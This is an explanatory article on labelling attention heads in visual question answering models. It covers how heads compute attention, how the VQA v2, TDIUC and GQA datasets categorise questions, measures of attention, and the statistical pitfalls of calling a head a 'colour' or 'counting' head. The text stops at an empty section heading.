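# Interpreting Attention Heads in Visual Question Answering Models

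## What are attention heads and dataset categories in visual question answering?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task in *VQA* and published about 0.76 million questions on 0.25 million images. Current VQA models are transformers, neural networks that represent their input as a sequence of vectors. Attention heads, small units that run in parallel within each layer, mix information between these vectors. A single model can have hundreds of heads or more. To understand how a model arrives at an answer, researchers have tried labelling individual heads, for example as a "counting head" or "colour head".

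The labels come from head contextualisation, in which a researcher takes a dataset whose questions or images already have categories and relates a head's behaviour to the categories in which it occurs. (The word "contextualisation" also has an older meaning, the mixing of surrounding context into a token's vector.) The quality of a label is limited by how behaviour is defined and which categories are used.

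Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen table with a red apple on it, a white bowl to the right of the apple and two cups further back. Someone might ask:

- What color is the apple?
- How many cups are there?
- What is to the left of the bowl?

The answers are "red", "two" and "apple". The colour question requires finding one object and identifying its colour. The counting question requires finding every object of a kind, and the position question requires finding one object by its position relative to another. If different heads do these jobs, comparing the heads across many questions of each type should show it.

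### What one head computes

A transformer receives the photograph as image tokens, each a vector standing for one region or patch, and the question as word tokens. Each layer then adds something to every token's vector. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, write this step as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $A_i^l$ is the sum of what the layer's attention heads contribute, and $F_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network that treats each position on its own. Only the heads carry information from one token to another.

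A head multiplies the vectors that enter it by learned matrices. The token that is receiving information gets a query, $q_i = W^q x_i$. Every token that might supply information gets a key, $k_j = W^k x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W^v x_j$. The match between query and key decides how much of each value goes into the result:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad o_i = W^O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

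Here $d$ is the length of the query vector. The left-hand formula is the softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The right-hand formula is the weighted sum of the values, followed by the output projection $W^O$, which returns the result to the width of the token's vector. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) instead describe the last step as joining the weighted sums of all heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Multiplying each head's weighted sum by its own slice of that matrix gives the same total, and lets us define the output of a single head.

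In this example with invented numbers, a head at the word "apple" in "What color is the apple?" has three image regions to attend to. Its query is $(2, 1, 0, 1)$, so $d = 4$ and $\sqrt{d} = 2$. Each value vector has two entries, one for redness and one for whiteness.

| Region | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
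| bowl | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| table | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is $(0.67, 0.24)$, which is mostly red with some white from the bowl. If the output projection triples the red component and discards the white one, the head adds about 2.0 to the vector of the word "apple" along the direction that represents "red".

The softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so raising one region's score lowers the weights of the others. If the bowl's scaled score rises from 1 to 2, the apple's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.47, even though the apple's key and the query haven't changed. A drop in a head's weight on an object for certain questions therefore doesn't by itself show that the object matched the query any less.

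### Encoder models and decoder models

Much of the work on heads from 2020 and 2021 used encoder models, which pick their answer from a fixed list. A typical example, *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019), runs an object detector over the image, keeps 36 objects, and makes each image token from an object's visual features and box coordinates. Nine layers process the words alone, five process the objects alone, and five cross-modality layers then combine the two. Each cross-modality layer has two separate cross-attention operations, one with queries from the words and keys and values from the objects, and the other with the reverse. Self-attention among the words and among the objects follows. The model predicts its answer from a marker token in front of the question. In pre-training it chose among 9,500 candidate answers, which covered roughly 90% of the questions in its three question-answering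 datasets.

VisualBERT, another encoder model of that period, has a single stream. Word and region tokens form one sequence, and every head can attend to both.

LLaVA and the Qwen-VL family are decoder models. They feed image tokens to a language model, which generates the answer. In LLaVA, the CLIP visual encoder and a projection matrix turn image patches into vectors that the language model can process alongside the question. The language model is a fine-tuned version of Vicuna, a text-only model. Qwen-VL models have the same general design but use different components. In the language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

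The phrase "a head that looks at the image" therefore means different things in different models. In LXMERT, a head that attends from words to objects puts all of its weight on image tokens for every question, because the architecture gives it nothing else to attend to. Only which objects get the weight, and how concentrated it is, can vary. A VisualBERT head divides its weight between words and image regions, so the image's share can also vary and has to be measured.

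In a decoder model, the share of a head's attention that goes to image tokens can also be measured, but it is harder to interpret. Researchers often measure it at the last position, where the model predicts the first word of the answer. A head may put little weight on image tokens there and still bring in visual information, by attending to a question word whose vector already contains visual information added by earlier heads. Low attention to the image is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't use it.

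When the image precedes the question in a decoder model, the image tokens cannot attend to the question, so a head's activity at those positions is the same for every question about that image. Any sensitivity to question type can appear only at the question tokens or later. The attention heads inside LLaVA's CLIP encoder never receive the question either. In LXMERT, the question can change the object vectors, but only once the cross-modality layers begin.

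### Three senses of "behaviour"

People say that a head "responds to colour questions" and may have any of three things in mind.

A head's attention pattern is the set of weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that it gives to each token for one input. Its output is the vector $o_i$ that it adds to a token's running representation. Its effect on the answer is how the answer, or the answer's probability, would change if the head's contribution were removed or replaced.

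A head can have the same attention pattern but a different output, and its output may not affect the answer. In the kitchen example, the pattern is $(0.67, 0.24, 0.09)$. If all three value vectors were set to zero, the pattern would stay the same, but the head would contribute nothing. If the output projection kept the whiteness and dropped the redness, the head would add a bit of "white" to the word "apple", even though most of its attention is on the apple. Even an output that plainly encodes "red" may not change the answer, if later layers don't use it or another head supplies the same information.

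Summaries of the attention pattern lose still more information. Kervadec and colleagues' k-number is the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the attention. In the kitchen example, it would be 2 regardless of which two regions received the attention. They warn that a head can be equally focused on two inputs but attend to quite different objects or words in each.

Yu and Ananiadou measured all three on a narrow task, naming the colour of an animal. They began with text, where the location of the colour is known exactly. They replaced each of 1,000 photographs with a sentence of the form "dog is brown" and asked Vicuna for the animal's colour. In the heads that mattered most, attention from the last position to the colour word averaged 0.768. It fell to 0.268 when they changed the animal in the sentence so that it no longer matched the question, and to 0.279 when they changed the animal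 in the question instead.

To examine the head's output, they multiplied the part that came from the colour word by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores. The correct colour had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.463 in the full vocabulary (1 would mean it always ranked first), compared with 0.002 for a random colour. To measure the head's effect, they added its output to the vector entering the layer and recorded how much the log probability of the correct answer rose. The colour word accounted for 99.82% of the rise.

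So the three measures agree on this task, which is less surprising given that Yu and Ananiadou had picked these heads for their importance to the answer. The log-probability score also misses any effect a head has through later layers, because it is based on a prediction made directly from the layer's input plus the head's output. The measures agree less on photographs. In 200 sampled examples that Yu and Ananiadou examined individually, the patches with the largest rise in log probability lay on the animal, while maps of attention averaged over all heads were typically harder to interpret.

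Most experiments in this field use one of three tools. Ablation removes a head's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative one, to see what changes. Activation patching copies a head's output from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the answer shifts toward the one for the first input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a category from a head's output. Ablation and patching test whether a head affects the model's behavior, while a probe can show only that the output contains information the model may or may not use.

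### Question types in VQA v2

The other half of a head label is the category, and the three main datasets arrive at their question categories in very different ways.

VQA v2 is the second version of the original dataset, designed to make guessing harder. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, noted that "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions starting with "How many" in the first version. To address this, they showed crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the same question made sense but had a different answer. The VQA project's website lists a total of 204,721 images and 1,105,904 questions, with ten human answers to each question.

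The VQA download page defines a question's type by its first few words, so nobody read the human-written questions to decide their type. If one listed phrase begins with another, questions that match the longer phrase do not count under the shorter one, according to a README in the VQA code repository. A separate field records the answer type as "yes/no", "number" or "other". The project publishes these annotations for all 658,111 training and validation questions.

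Such types are easy to assign and reproducible, but opening words are a poor guide to the task. *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022) reports that "how many" questions make up 11% of the dataset and colour questions 9%, while openings such as "is the", "is there" and "does the" make up 29.2%. "Is the" can introduce a question about colour, position, weather or almost anything else. *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering* (2017) gives the example "How many people does the jet seat?", which begins like a counting question but can't be answered by counting people in the image. To isolate true counting questions, that study filtered VQA v2 and kept 47,542 of the 57,606 training questions with the answer type "number". The remaining 17% or so included questions about the time and questions that require reading digits in the image. If a head is labelled a "counting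 head" based on the answer type "number", the label may therefore partly reflect these other questions.

### Task types in TDIUC

Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, sorted questions by the task they pose. Their dataset, the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC), has 1,654,167 questions on 167,437 images, in 12 types:

| Type | Questions |
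|---|---|
| Object presence | 657,134 |
| Absurd (the question does not apply to the image) | 366,654 |
| Colour | 195,564 |
| Counting | 164,762 |
| Subordinate object recognition ("What kind of furniture is in the picture?") | 93,555 |
| Scene | 66,706 |
| Position | 38,326 |
| Sport | 31,644 |
| Other attributes | 28,676 |
| Activity | 8,530 |
| Sentiment | 2,095 |
| Utility ("What object can be used to break glass?") | 521 |

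The questions come from three sources. Many are from older datasets, and Kafle and Kanan sorted these by type using templates and regular expressions. An imported colour question had to contain the word "color" and have a common colour as its answer; an imported counting question had to begin with "How many" and have an answer from 1 to 16. They generated other questions from existing annotations of the objects in each image, for instance by counting the marked cups and filling in a template. Twelve trained volunteers wrote the sentiment and utility questions, which were hard to generate from templates.

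The way these questions were made affects what each category tests. Kafle and Kanan generated position questions by comparing the boxes around objects, but dropped "above" and "below" questions because the results were unreliable. If a head stands out on TDIUC's position questions, that is mainly evidence about left and right. The absurd questions all have the same answer, "Does Not Apply". The categories also differ in size. An average over utility questions rests on 521 examples, while the dataset has more than 650,000 object presence questions.

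### Functions in GQA

In *GQA*, each question's category is set before the question is written. Hudson and Manning (2019) started from the scene graphs in *Visual Genome* (2016), a crowdsourced collection of image annotations. A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. Their program walks through each graph, picks one of 524 sentence patterns and fills it in. It produced 22,669,678 questions on 113,018 images.

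Each GQA question comes with a functional program, a list of the steps that lead to the answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the steps are to select the table, filter for white, relate to the apple that is on it, and query the colour. Hudson and Manning derive two types from these programs. The structural type depends on the final step and can be verify, query, choose, logical or compare. The semantic type gives the subject of the question: object, attribute, category, relation or global, which covers properties of the whole scene such as the weather. Kervadec and colleagues divided the questions more finely, into groups based on 54 functions such as "filter color" and "verify size", with some overlap between groups.

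Most studies use a smaller, balanced version in which no answer dominates its group so heavily. Hudson and Manning give its size as 1.7 million questions, but *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (2021) reports using splits that total about 1.18 million, including 132,000 for validation.

Since the program generates the wording, there is little room for error about what a GQA question asks. The price is that the questions are artificial, and that GQA has only the types its makers wrote patterns for. Their catalogue has no counting type at all. The kitchen questions fall out like this:

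| Question | VQA v2 | TDIUC | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the apple? | opening words "what color ..."; answer type "other" | colour | query, attribute |
| How many cups are there? | opening words "how many"; answer type "number" | counting | no matching type |
| What is to the left of the bowl? | opening words "what is ..."; answer type "other" | position | query, relation |

The three schemes roughly agree on how to categorize "What color is the apple?", though they use different evidence. VQA v2 uses the opening words, TDIUC uses the word "color" together with the answer "red", and GQA uses a program that selects the apple and queries its colour. They disagree when the question is rephrased as "Is the apple red?" VQA v2 groups it with thousands of unrelated questions that open with "is the". It fails TDIUC's rule for imported colour questions because it lacks the word "color".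 In GQA it is still an attribute question, but its structural type changes from query to verify. Both wordings require nearly the same visual work, so a head that separates them under VQA v2's scheme may be responding to grammar or to the kind of answer the question calls for.

### Image topics from COCO

Image topics usually come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), the photo collection that supplies all of VQA v2's real images and many of those in TDIUC and GQA. According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, Mechanical Turk workers labelled the images in three rounds. They first named the categories of object in an image, then marked where each object was, then outlined it pixel by pixel. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced the collection, lists 91 categories, but the 2014 release omitted 11 of them, leaving the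 80 that *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and most current work count.

COCO also groups its object categories into super-categories, such as furniture (which includes chair and couch), animals, vehicles and food, but it doesn't assign a topic to an image as a whole. An image contains 7.7 objects on average. The kitchen photograph has an apple (food), a bowl and cups (kitchen) and a table (furniture). To decide whether the picture is about food, the researcher has to choose a rule, such as going by the largest object, going by the most common super-category, or counting any image with food in it. Two studies of the same heads and images could report different topic preferences because they chose different rules.

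Topic and question type are also correlated. Kafle and Kanan generated sport questions only for images whose annotations include equipment for exactly one sport, and they inferred that a room was a bathroom if it contained a toilet and a sink. If a head is more active on TDIUC's sport questions, we can't tell from the category alone whether it responds to the question type or to the rackets, bats and skis in the images. Asking all three questions about the same kitchen table avoids this problem because the image stays fixed while the question type changes.

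## How does a head get a label from these categories?

Researchers usually call a head a "colour head" after measuring many heads on many questions and finding one whose measurement differs between colour questions and the rest. "Head contextualisation" is a working name for this procedure, not a standard term. The verb "contextualize" comes from *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021), which sets out design goals for a tool that displays the attention patterns of a small LXMERT-style model. One goal was to let users who noticed an interesting head "contextualize it with the rest of the dataset" by checking whether it responds to certain tasks, such as finding a colour, or topics, such as clothing. *VisQA* also uses the verb for relating a head to the heads connected to it.

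The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a number that measures a head's behaviour on one question.
2. Record it for every head and every question.
3. Group the questions by category.
4. For each head, compare each category with all the others.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Repeat the comparison on questions that played no part in choosing the head.
7. Write the label.

Steps 1 to 4 are enough to produce a label. VisQA's statistics panel, for example, shows how focused a selected head is on each of about 1,500 image-question pairs, broken down by the operations in GQA's functional programs. Four of the six outside experts who tried the tool called this panel its least useful feature, mostly because they found it hard to understand. Others used it to check whether a head was behaving unusually on the question they were examining.

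The grouping step predates work on attention heads in VQA. *Improved Fusion of Visual and Language Representations by Dense Symmetric Co-Attention* (2018) reports the mean and standard deviation of a model's attention weights for each of the 55 question types in VQA v2. Those weights were spread over four layers of an image network, so the results describe layers rather than heads.

### Measures of attention

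The simplest measure is attention mass, the total weight that a head gives to image tokens:

$$m = \sum_{j \in V} \alpha_j$$

Here $V$ is the set of image tokens and $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight from one chosen position to token $j$. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) measured this sum at the marker token in front of the text in UNITER, a single-stream encoder model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The model usually predicts the answer from that token's final vector. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured the sum at the answer token in LLaVA models.

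Attention mass needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the mass a head would have if it spread its attention evenly. Bi and colleagues' inputs average about 650 tokens, of which 576 are image tokens, so the baseline is 0.89 and a mass of 0.6 is well below it. The baseline also changes with the model. LLaVA 1.6 uses more image tokens than LLaVA 1.5, and in the 7-billion-parameter version almost every head gives more attention to the image, which Bi and colleagues attribute partly to the extra tokens.

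Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, build the baseline into the measure. They divide the average weight on an image token by the average weight on any token:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in V}\alpha_j}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\alpha_j} = \frac{M}{N}\,m$$

$N$ is the number of image tokens and $M$ is the total number of tokens. The second equality holds because a head's attention weights add up to 1. A head that attends evenly to all tokens has $R = 1$. When image tokens make up most of the input, $R$ can't be much higher than 1. With 576 image tokens out of 650, it can't exceed 1.13.

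Neither $m$ nor $R$ depends on how the attention is distributed within the image. Entropy does. Let $p_j = \alpha_j / m$ be the share of the image attention that goes to token $j$. Then

$$H = -\sum_{j \in V} p_j \log p_j$$

is 0 when one image token gets everything, and rises to $\log N$ when all of them get the same.

Peng and colleagues computed $R$ and $H$ for the heads of five models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 1,500 questions that require reading text in images. $R$ and $H$ rose together almost linearly, with average correlations from 0.92 to 0.99. Heads that gave the image more attention therefore usually spread that attention more widely, although Peng and colleagues present the correlation as support for the idea that heads which process the image are both attentive and focused. The heads that concentrated on the relevant part of the image were exceptions,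 with high $R$ for their level of $H$. Peng and colleagues therefore select heads with a high $R$ and a low $H/R$. Selecting on $R$ alone gave heads that focused less on the relevant part of the image.

Bi and colleagues turn entropy into a concentration score, $C = 1 - H/\log_2 N$, where $H$ and $N$ cover all tokens, not only image tokens. They added it because attention mass alone gave inconsistent results for the same model on different datasets. The formula uses a base-2 logarithm in the denominator but doesn't specify the base used for the entropy. Anyone reproducing the score should check this, because if the entropy uses a natural logarithm, perfectly even attention scores 0.31 instead of 0.

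Kervadec and colleagues' k-number, the number of tokens that cover 90% of the attention, is cruder but easier to read. As a formula:

$$k = \min\Big\{\, n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \Big\}$$

where $\alpha_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest weight. With five tokens:

| Weights | Running total | k-number | As a share of tokens | Entropy (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.17, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.75, 0.92 | 2 | 40% | 0.80 |
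| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 | 5 | 100% | 1.61 |

Jaunet and colleagues use the share, and colour each head by whether that share is below 12%, 25%, 50% or 99%. In a model with 36 image tokens, the lowest band means that at most four objects receive nearly all the attention. In a question of eight tokens, a single token is 12.5% of the total, so a head that attends to words can't reach the lowest band even if it attends to only one. Question types differ in typical length, so a difference in k-number between two types may partly reflect a difference in length. Using the raw count doesn't remove the problem, because a head that spreads its attention evenly has a higher count on a longer question.

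A k-number also describes only one row of the attention pattern, the weights from one attending token. To get one number per head and question, Jaunet and colleagues let the user take the minimum, median or maximum over the rows. The choice can change the head's label. If four of ten question words each attend to a single object and the other six spread their attention over the whole image, the head counts as unfocused by the median but very focused by the minimum.

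In step 1, one can record the length of the head's output vector or the drop in accuracy after ablation instead of attention. A trained classifier can also replace the hand-picked measure.

### Selectivity

To compare one category with the rest, divide the difference between the two means by the typical spread within the groups:

$$s_{h,c} = \frac{\bar{a}_{h,c} - \bar{a}_{h,\text{rest}}}{\sigma_{h,c}}$$

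Here $\bar{a}_{h,c}$ is the average measurement for head $h$ on category $c$, $\bar{a}_{h,\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other questions, and $\sigma_{h,c}$ is the standard deviation pooled over the two groups. Say a head's attention mass averages 0.50 on colour questions and 0.44 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Its selectivity for colour is 0.5. A second head averages 0.05 and 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its raw difference is only half as large, but its selectivity is 1.5, because the two groups overlap much less. (If the measure is the k-number, a negative score means that the head is more focused on that category.)

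Researchers should report the size of the score along with any significance test, since VQA datasets are large enough to make trivial differences statistically significant. If we treat TDIUC's questions as independent, a selectivity of 0.005 is significant at the 5% level for colour, one of its largest question types, while the threshold for utility, the smallest, is 0.09.

The questions aren't independent, though. TDIUC has about ten per image, and a head may behave similarly on all ten, which makes the real uncertainty larger than the formula gives. A simple remedy is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole images, with all their questions.

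### When a head is active and where it looks

Selectivity labels a head by when it is active, so the researcher needs only the category of each question. Labelling a head by where it attends also requires image annotations, such as a box or outline around the object the question is about.

The two kinds of label can differ. In the kitchen photograph, a head that always attends to the object mentioned in the question has the same attention mass whether that object is the apple, the cups or the bowl. Its selectivity for any question type is therefore zero, even though its behaviour is quite specific. Another head might attend to the image much more on colour questions, but always to the same corner of the tablecloth.

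Bi and colleagues' comparison of question types gives a label of the first kind. Their questions all asked for a number from 1 to 7, but named the thing to count in different ways: "objects", a specific word such as "people", or a broad word such as "beings". On average over 5,700 samples, some heads, such as head 12 in layer 30, attended to the image more when the question named a specific object. Since all the questions involve counting, the comparison can't show whether this head has anything to do with counting in particular. They also relied on reading heat maps of averages, without correcting for the number of heads.

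Cao and colleagues produced both kinds of label for UNITER in 2020, using Flickr30k Entities, a dataset of captioned photographs that links phrases in each caption to regions of the image. They first looked for heads that carry information between image and text. A head counted as an "image-to-text head" on a given example if at least one image token gave more than half of its attention to the text. The most consistent head met this condition on 92% of examples, some heads never did, and only 15% of the 144 heads did so more than half the time. Cao and colleagues concluded that a subset of heads specialises in cross-modal attention.

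The condition is lenient because one region is enough to meet it. UNITER typically receives 36 regions, and if each had an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold, the head would qualify on 84% of images. The ranking of heads is therefore more informative than the percentages.

They then asked where these heads look. For each linked region and phrase, they recorded the largest weight from the region to any word of the phrase, and compared it with the same quantity for a random phrase. The results below are for the head with the highest average in each category:

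| Category of the region | Top head (layer-head) | Weight on the right phrase | Highest average for a random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 9-12 | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Instruments | 11-8 | 0.244 | 0.091 |
| Vehicles | 9-12 | 0.194 | 0.112 |
| People | 9-12 | 0.165 | 0.106 |
| Clothing | 9-3 | 0.157 | 0.092 |
| Scene | 9-12 | 0.151 | 0.111 |
| Body parts | 9-3 | 0.108 | 0.084 |

Some of head 9-12's weight on the correct phrase comes from its general tendency to attend to words, since it also gives 0.106 to a random phrase (last column). Without that baseline, it would look like a specialist for people. The head also ranks first in four quite different categories, so "people head" or "animal head" would be a poor label. The weights from phrase to region were smaller. For clothing, the best head gave 0.040 to the right region, and the best head for random regions also gave 0.040.

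Cao and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the weights of all 144 heads together. It was 52% accurate at deciding whether a phrase referred to a region, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. It was 75% accurate at identifying which of eight categories a linked pair belonged to, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, though always naming the most common category would beat 12.5% if that category is much more common than the others. Attention in UNITER varied with the kind of object much more reliably than it singled out the right object, which is a reason not to infer where a head attends from when it is active.

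*VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of search interactive. The tool splits each head's attention into four parts: within the text, within the image, from text to image and from image to text. It then shows a grid with one cell per head, coloured by a statistic the user chooses. The tool was demonstrated on KD-VLP, an encoder model, with 100 saved examples. Head 8 in layer 11 had the highest average attention between text and image. In an example with a girl running through a garden, this head's heat map covered the girl for the token referring to her and the plants for the word "plants".

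Users can also add their own statistics. Aflalo and colleagues looked for heads that match people in the text to people in the picture by computing the rank correlation between a head's heat map for a person token and an outline of that person drawn by a separate segmentation model. Head 9 in layer 8 scored particularly high, and the average was above 0.5 for middle and later layers, compared with less than 0.1 for early ones. A head that simply favours the middle of the picture might also score high, since people are often there in photographs. Comparing each heat map with the outline of a different person would help to rule that out.

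More recent work includes such controls. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) scores a head by taking the log of its share of image attention inside the box that contains the evidence and subtracting the log of its average share in two other boxes of the same area. Peng and colleagues divide a head's average weight on the relevant image tokens by its average weight on all image tokens. If a relevant box of 24 tokens gets an attention mass of 0.1 and the whole image of 576 tokens gets 0.6, this ratio is 4.

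A score can also combine the amount of attention with its location. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked it about each panel in turn. With $A_{k,j}$ as a head's attention mass on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$, their gaze score is

$$G = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

Gandikota and Bau chose not to normalise by total image attention, so that a head which barely attends to the image can't score well. But this means an unselective head can outscore a selective one. A head that spreads a mass of 0.9 evenly over the six panels scores 0.15, while a head that always puts its mass of 0.12 on the right panel scores only 0.12. Subtracting the average attention on the other five panels would reverse the order. The top heads they display do follow the question from panel to panel, so this problem matters more for heads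 further down the ranking.

They also ranked the same heads by two older criteria, one based on unusually high image attention and the other on image attention that is both high and spatially concentrated. The three top-10 lists hardly overlapped, and only 13 heads were in all three top-100 lists. Three random lists of 100 from the model's 1,152 heads would share about one head, so the criteria are somewhat related, but most heads that count as "visual" by one criterion don't count as visual by another.

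*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) uses attention to check labels obtained in another way. It reports the average attention on image tokens for the top 30 heads of each function, and the vision-related heads mostly attend to the image.

### False positives and held-out data

*Chop Chop BERT* (2021) examined VisualBERT by question type. VisualBERT has 144 heads, like UNITER, so comparing each head on each of TDIUC's 12 types takes 144 × 12 = 1,728 tests. If no head is selective for anything, about 86 of these tests will pass a 5% threshold by chance. Heads in the same layer receive the same vectors, so the tests aren't independent. This makes the actual number of false positives more variable but doesn't change the expected number. For Qwen3-VL-8B, there would be 13,824 tests and about 691 false positives.

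The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,728 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00003. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, though it also misses heads with weak but real preferences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more forgiving. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one for which

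$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{i}{1728}$$

and accept that test and all those before it. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted results are then false (assuming the tests are independent or positively related). For comparison, if 200 of the 1,728 tests pass an uncorrected threshold, we should expect about 80 of them to be false.

Choosing the highest-scoring head for a category inflates its score, even when the tests themselves are sound. If none of 144 heads had any preference, the highest score for a given category would typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. That head's score would fall to around zero when measured again on new questions. The new questions should be about different images, because quirks of particular photographs would otherwise affect both measurements.

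Gandikota and Bau found their heads using published comics and tested them on a separate set of 500 strips made with an image generator. *Look at Where You Think* selected heads using 96 questions, then repeated the ranking on a second dataset. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.80 and shared six of their top eight heads.

Agreement of this kind can depend on how many heads you compare. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), rankings from two datasets had the same top head and shared 85 of their top 100, but the overlap was only about a third when the lists were cut to between three and eight heads. So a label for the top 100 heads as a group might transfer to new data even if the label for the fourth-ranked head doesn't.

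### Question type or image topic?

Correcting for multiple tests and using held-out data protect against labels that arise by chance, but they don't help if the category is correlated with something else that drives the head.

A hypothetical head has an activity of 0.6 on sports images and 0.2 on all others, whatever the question. In this example, 90% of "what sport" questions are about sports images, but only 10% of other questions are.

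| Questions | On sports images (activity 0.6) | On other images (activity 0.2) | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What sport" | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 |
| All others | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24 |

The standard deviation within each group is 0.12, so the head's selectivity for "what sport" questions is 0.32 / 0.12, or about 2.7, even though the head doesn't respond to the question at all. Its mean is 0.6 on sports images and 0.2 on other images for both kinds of question. The selectivity would survive a Bonferroni correction on any reasonably large dataset, and it would replicate on new images, since they have the same correlation between question and topic.

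The reverse mistake is also possible. A head that responds to "what sport" questions regardless of the image will seem selective for sports images until someone splits the data by question type.

This confound is realistic in modern decoder models. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates how much each head of LLaVA-1.5-7B contributes to carrying image information into the text, and reports that the pattern across heads is consistent within an object category or super-category. If these contributions vary with image content, they will also vary somewhat with any question type associated with particular content.

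Splitting by topic works only if each topic has questions of both kinds. If every "what sport" question is about a sports image, we can compare those questions with others only on sports images. Where an image has several questions, a better check is to shuffle the question types among them and recompute the selectivity many times. For the invented head, the shuffled scores would all be 2.7 too, because its activity is the same for every question about an image. The original score of 2.7 would then be no evidence that the head responds more to the question type itself.

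*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) provides a precedent from text-only models. It tests whether certain heads in GPT-2 favour particular domains of knowledge. It sorts factual statements by subject and by answer, and examines the heads separately in each category. A language model assigned the categories, and the researchers checked them by hand.

Another option is to design questions that can't be answered from the category alone. In the multiple-choice test in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), the model receives several images and a category that appears in only one of them. All four candidate captions mention the category, and the three wrong ones belong to other images of the same category. The model can use the category to find the right image, but it has to use the content of that image to choose the caption.

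Topic is the easiest confound to see, but question types can also differ in length, in the size of the objects they ask about, and in whether the answer is a number or a word. A researcher can split the questions by any of these, though each split makes the groups smaller.

### Writing the label

A head's short name usually implies more than the measurements support. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which studies a language model, is unusually explicit about its naming rule. It removes each head, collects the 1,000 tokens whose prediction worsens most, and names the head after the pattern that accounts for the largest share of them. A head is labeled a bracket-matching head, for example, if 30% of those tokens involve matching brackets, 20% involve common word sequences, 10% involve sequences with gaps and 40% have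 no explanation.

That is a reasonable convention as long as the percentages stay attached to the name. The equivalent label for a VQA head would include the measure, the dataset and the comparison. For head 9-12 in UNITER, it would be "image regions attend more to the phrase that describes them than to a random phrase in Flickr30k Entities, most strongly for animals". This is clumsier than "animal head", but it doesn't imply that the head is specific to animals, since the head does much the same for people, vehicles and scenes.

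## Do heads behave differently for different question types?

Kervadec and colleagues found heads that concentrate on a few objects for some question types and spread their attention almost evenly for others. These heads were in a small encoder model from 2021 that had near-perfect information about the image. A model of the same design that relied on an object detector showed much less variation between question types. The evidence for current decoder models is less complete, because most studies either compare question types without separating the heads or separate the heads but use only one type of question.

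### Perfect and imperfect vision

Kervadec and colleagues suspected that VQA models guess because their vision is poor. If the detector misses the knife that a question is about, the model can't work out the answer by reasoning, and its best bet is the most common answer to similar questions. To test this, they trained two small versions of LXMERT, with vectors of length 128 and four heads per layer (LXMERT has 768 and 12). The ordinary model received objects from a detector. The "oracle" model received every object that GQA's annotators had marked in the image. Each object came as a box and a code for its class, and the version used for later experiments also encoded its attributes.

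The oracle answered 91.5% of GQA's validation questions correctly, and a detector-based baseline answered 61.7%. The gap was especially large on questions whose correct answer is rare for their type, where Jaunet and colleagues report accuracies of about 80% for the oracle and 20% for the baseline. The detector found 75.8% of the objects needed for these questions and 77.1% of those needed for questions with common answers, so harder-to-detect objects don't seem to explain the larger gap.

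### Heads that switch between focus and spread

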